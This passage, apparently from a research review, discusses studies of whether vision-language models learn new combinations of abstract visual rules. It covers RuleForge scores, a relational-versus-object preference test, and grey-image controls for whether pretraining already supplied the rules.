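Narrow training again lowered performance on other tasks, with a model trained only on the coordinate images falling from 50.9 to 41.9 percent on a broad set of ordinary visual questions. When these images made up a third of the training data and ordinary questions the rest, the model scored 51.9 percent on the ordinary questions and kept more than 80 percent of the gain on the lowest-point question. Each mixture had only one training run, so small differences between mixtures mean little.

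### New combinations of abstract rules

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) is the most direct test of abstract rules. Each problem has six images that follow a rule and six that don't. The rules include counting, containment, symmetry and contact. Xu and colleagues trained four models on 57 basic rules and 40 combinations, then tested them on 24 new combinations. Each model had to choose the rule from a list and state it in its own words. The table gives percentage scores on the new combinations before and after all the training.

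| Model | Choosing the rule | Stating the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 35.0 / 67.1 | 1.0 / 1.6 |
| Show-o2-1.5B | 25.0 / 42.3 | 6.7 / 1.4 |
| UniLIP-3B | 37.6 / 66.0 | 0.2 / 16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.5 / 58.7 | 0.7 / 1.7 |

Three models became much better at choosing the rule. Qwen3-VL-4B got slightly worse, although its accuracy on new images of the trained rules rose from 42.3 to 87.3 percent. It apparently learned to recognise the trained rules but not to combine them better. Each model was trained only once, so the small decline may be due to chance, but the difference between the two tests is too large for chance to explain.

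Choosing a rule is also easier than stating it, because a model that notices only one of the two conditions may be able to eliminate most wrong options. Stating the rule requires both conditions, and only UniLIP-3B improved substantially at that.

Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-6-Sol, one of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, without further training. It chose the right rule from a list for 84.1 percent of the new combinations, more than any of the trained models, and for 68.8 percent of the 57 basic rules and 40 combinations used for training. However, it stated the rule correctly for only 5.3 percent of the new combinations. The new combinations were evidently easier to pick from a list, so the drop in the trained models' scores on them probably understates how much accuracy they lost on unfamiliar rules.

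GPT-6-Sol did much better when given the rule in words and asked to write a program that draws images that follow it and images that break it. Its images fitted the rule 85.4 percent of the time for familiar rules and 83.4 percent for the new combinations, while UniLIP-3B fell from 71.0 to 38.4 percent on the same test. GPT-6-Sol had fuller instructions, so the overall levels aren't comparable, but its score barely fell on the new combinations. It seems to have more trouble finding a combined rule from pictures than applying one.

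### When a relational answer is a preference

*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) uses a test from developmental psychology to check whether models attend to relations or to objects. A model sees two example images, each called, say, a "XXX". In both examples, the objects might follow the pattern small, large, small. The model then chooses which of two new images is also a "XXX". One repeats the pattern with new objects, and the other reuses the example objects but breaks the pattern.

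Neither choice is wrong, because the examples don't show whether the word refers to the pattern or to the objects. The test therefore measures a preference, and a model that always chooses familiar objects may still be able to recognise the pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the relational image 42.5 percent of the time when it answered directly and 99.9 percent when asked to reason step by step, so it could identify the relation even though its direct answers usually didn't reflect it.

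GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all chose the relational image every time when answering directly. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5 percent when the shared relation was an equal number of objects, so its preference for relations varies by rule.

Minegishi and colleagues also varied the number of objects from 2 to 20. Many of the models that did not already have a strong preference chose the relational image more often as the number of objects grew. InternVL3-14B went from choosing it 10 percent of the time to 83 percent. GPT-5.4-mini chose it 48 percent of the time with two objects, 23 percent with three and 67 percent with twenty.

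This rise doesn't show that the models extended a rule to larger sets. The experiment didn't train them on small sets, and a pattern may be easier to notice when it covers twenty objects. A test of set-size extrapolation would have to state the rule clearly and include a wrong answer.

### Did the model already know the rule?

The main objection to these studies is that a model may have already learned the "unseen" rule in pretraining. "Largest", "farthest" and "inside" are everyday words, and the pretraining data probably included pictures that illustrate them. Further training might then only teach the model to apply rules it had already learned. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yue and others, which found that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's existing ways of reasoning more likely, without adding new ones.

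Generating fresh images answers only part of this objection. Yang and colleagues' programs create new problems throughout training, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Xu and colleagues checked for duplicate images and kept the 24 test combinations out of training. These measures prevent a model from recognising a particular problem, but they don't ensure that an idea such as "more outlines than filled shapes" is new to the model.

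Comparing scores before and after training shows how much a model improved, but not why. Ye and colleagues trained two models on ordinary geometry problems with every image replaced by a plain grey one, then tested them on real images. The smaller model still improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, and the larger one 78 percent as much. Much of the improvement therefore came from something other than learning to interpret images, such as better reasoning or answer habits.

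The same control gave a very different result for the coordinate images. After 30 training steps, models trained on real images were 35 points more accurate on the lowest-point question than models trained on grey images, which had barely improved. Ye and colleagues also added a caption to each training image so that the model could work out the answer from text. This reduced the gain from 32 points to 12, even though the model saw the same images and earned similar rewards.

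Training on real images also helped with points that the starting model could not identify. Accuracy at giving the coordinate of these points rose from 14.3 to 62.9 percent, while training on grey images brought no improvement. This is the best evidence that further training taught a visual skill. It doesn't show that the model learned a new relation, since it surely already knew the word "lowest". The image encoder stayed fixed, so the model must have learned to make better use of visual information it already received.

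The objection is hard to avoid when the test asks its questions in words, because a question can describe an untrained rule only with words the model understands. A zero-shot test of this kind therefore always draws on concepts from pretraining. Researchers could instead teach an unfamiliar relation through examples and give it a made-up name, as Minegishi and colleagues did with familiar patterns. This approach would also need examples that rule out the object-based interpretation, and a check that the model could not apply the relation before training.
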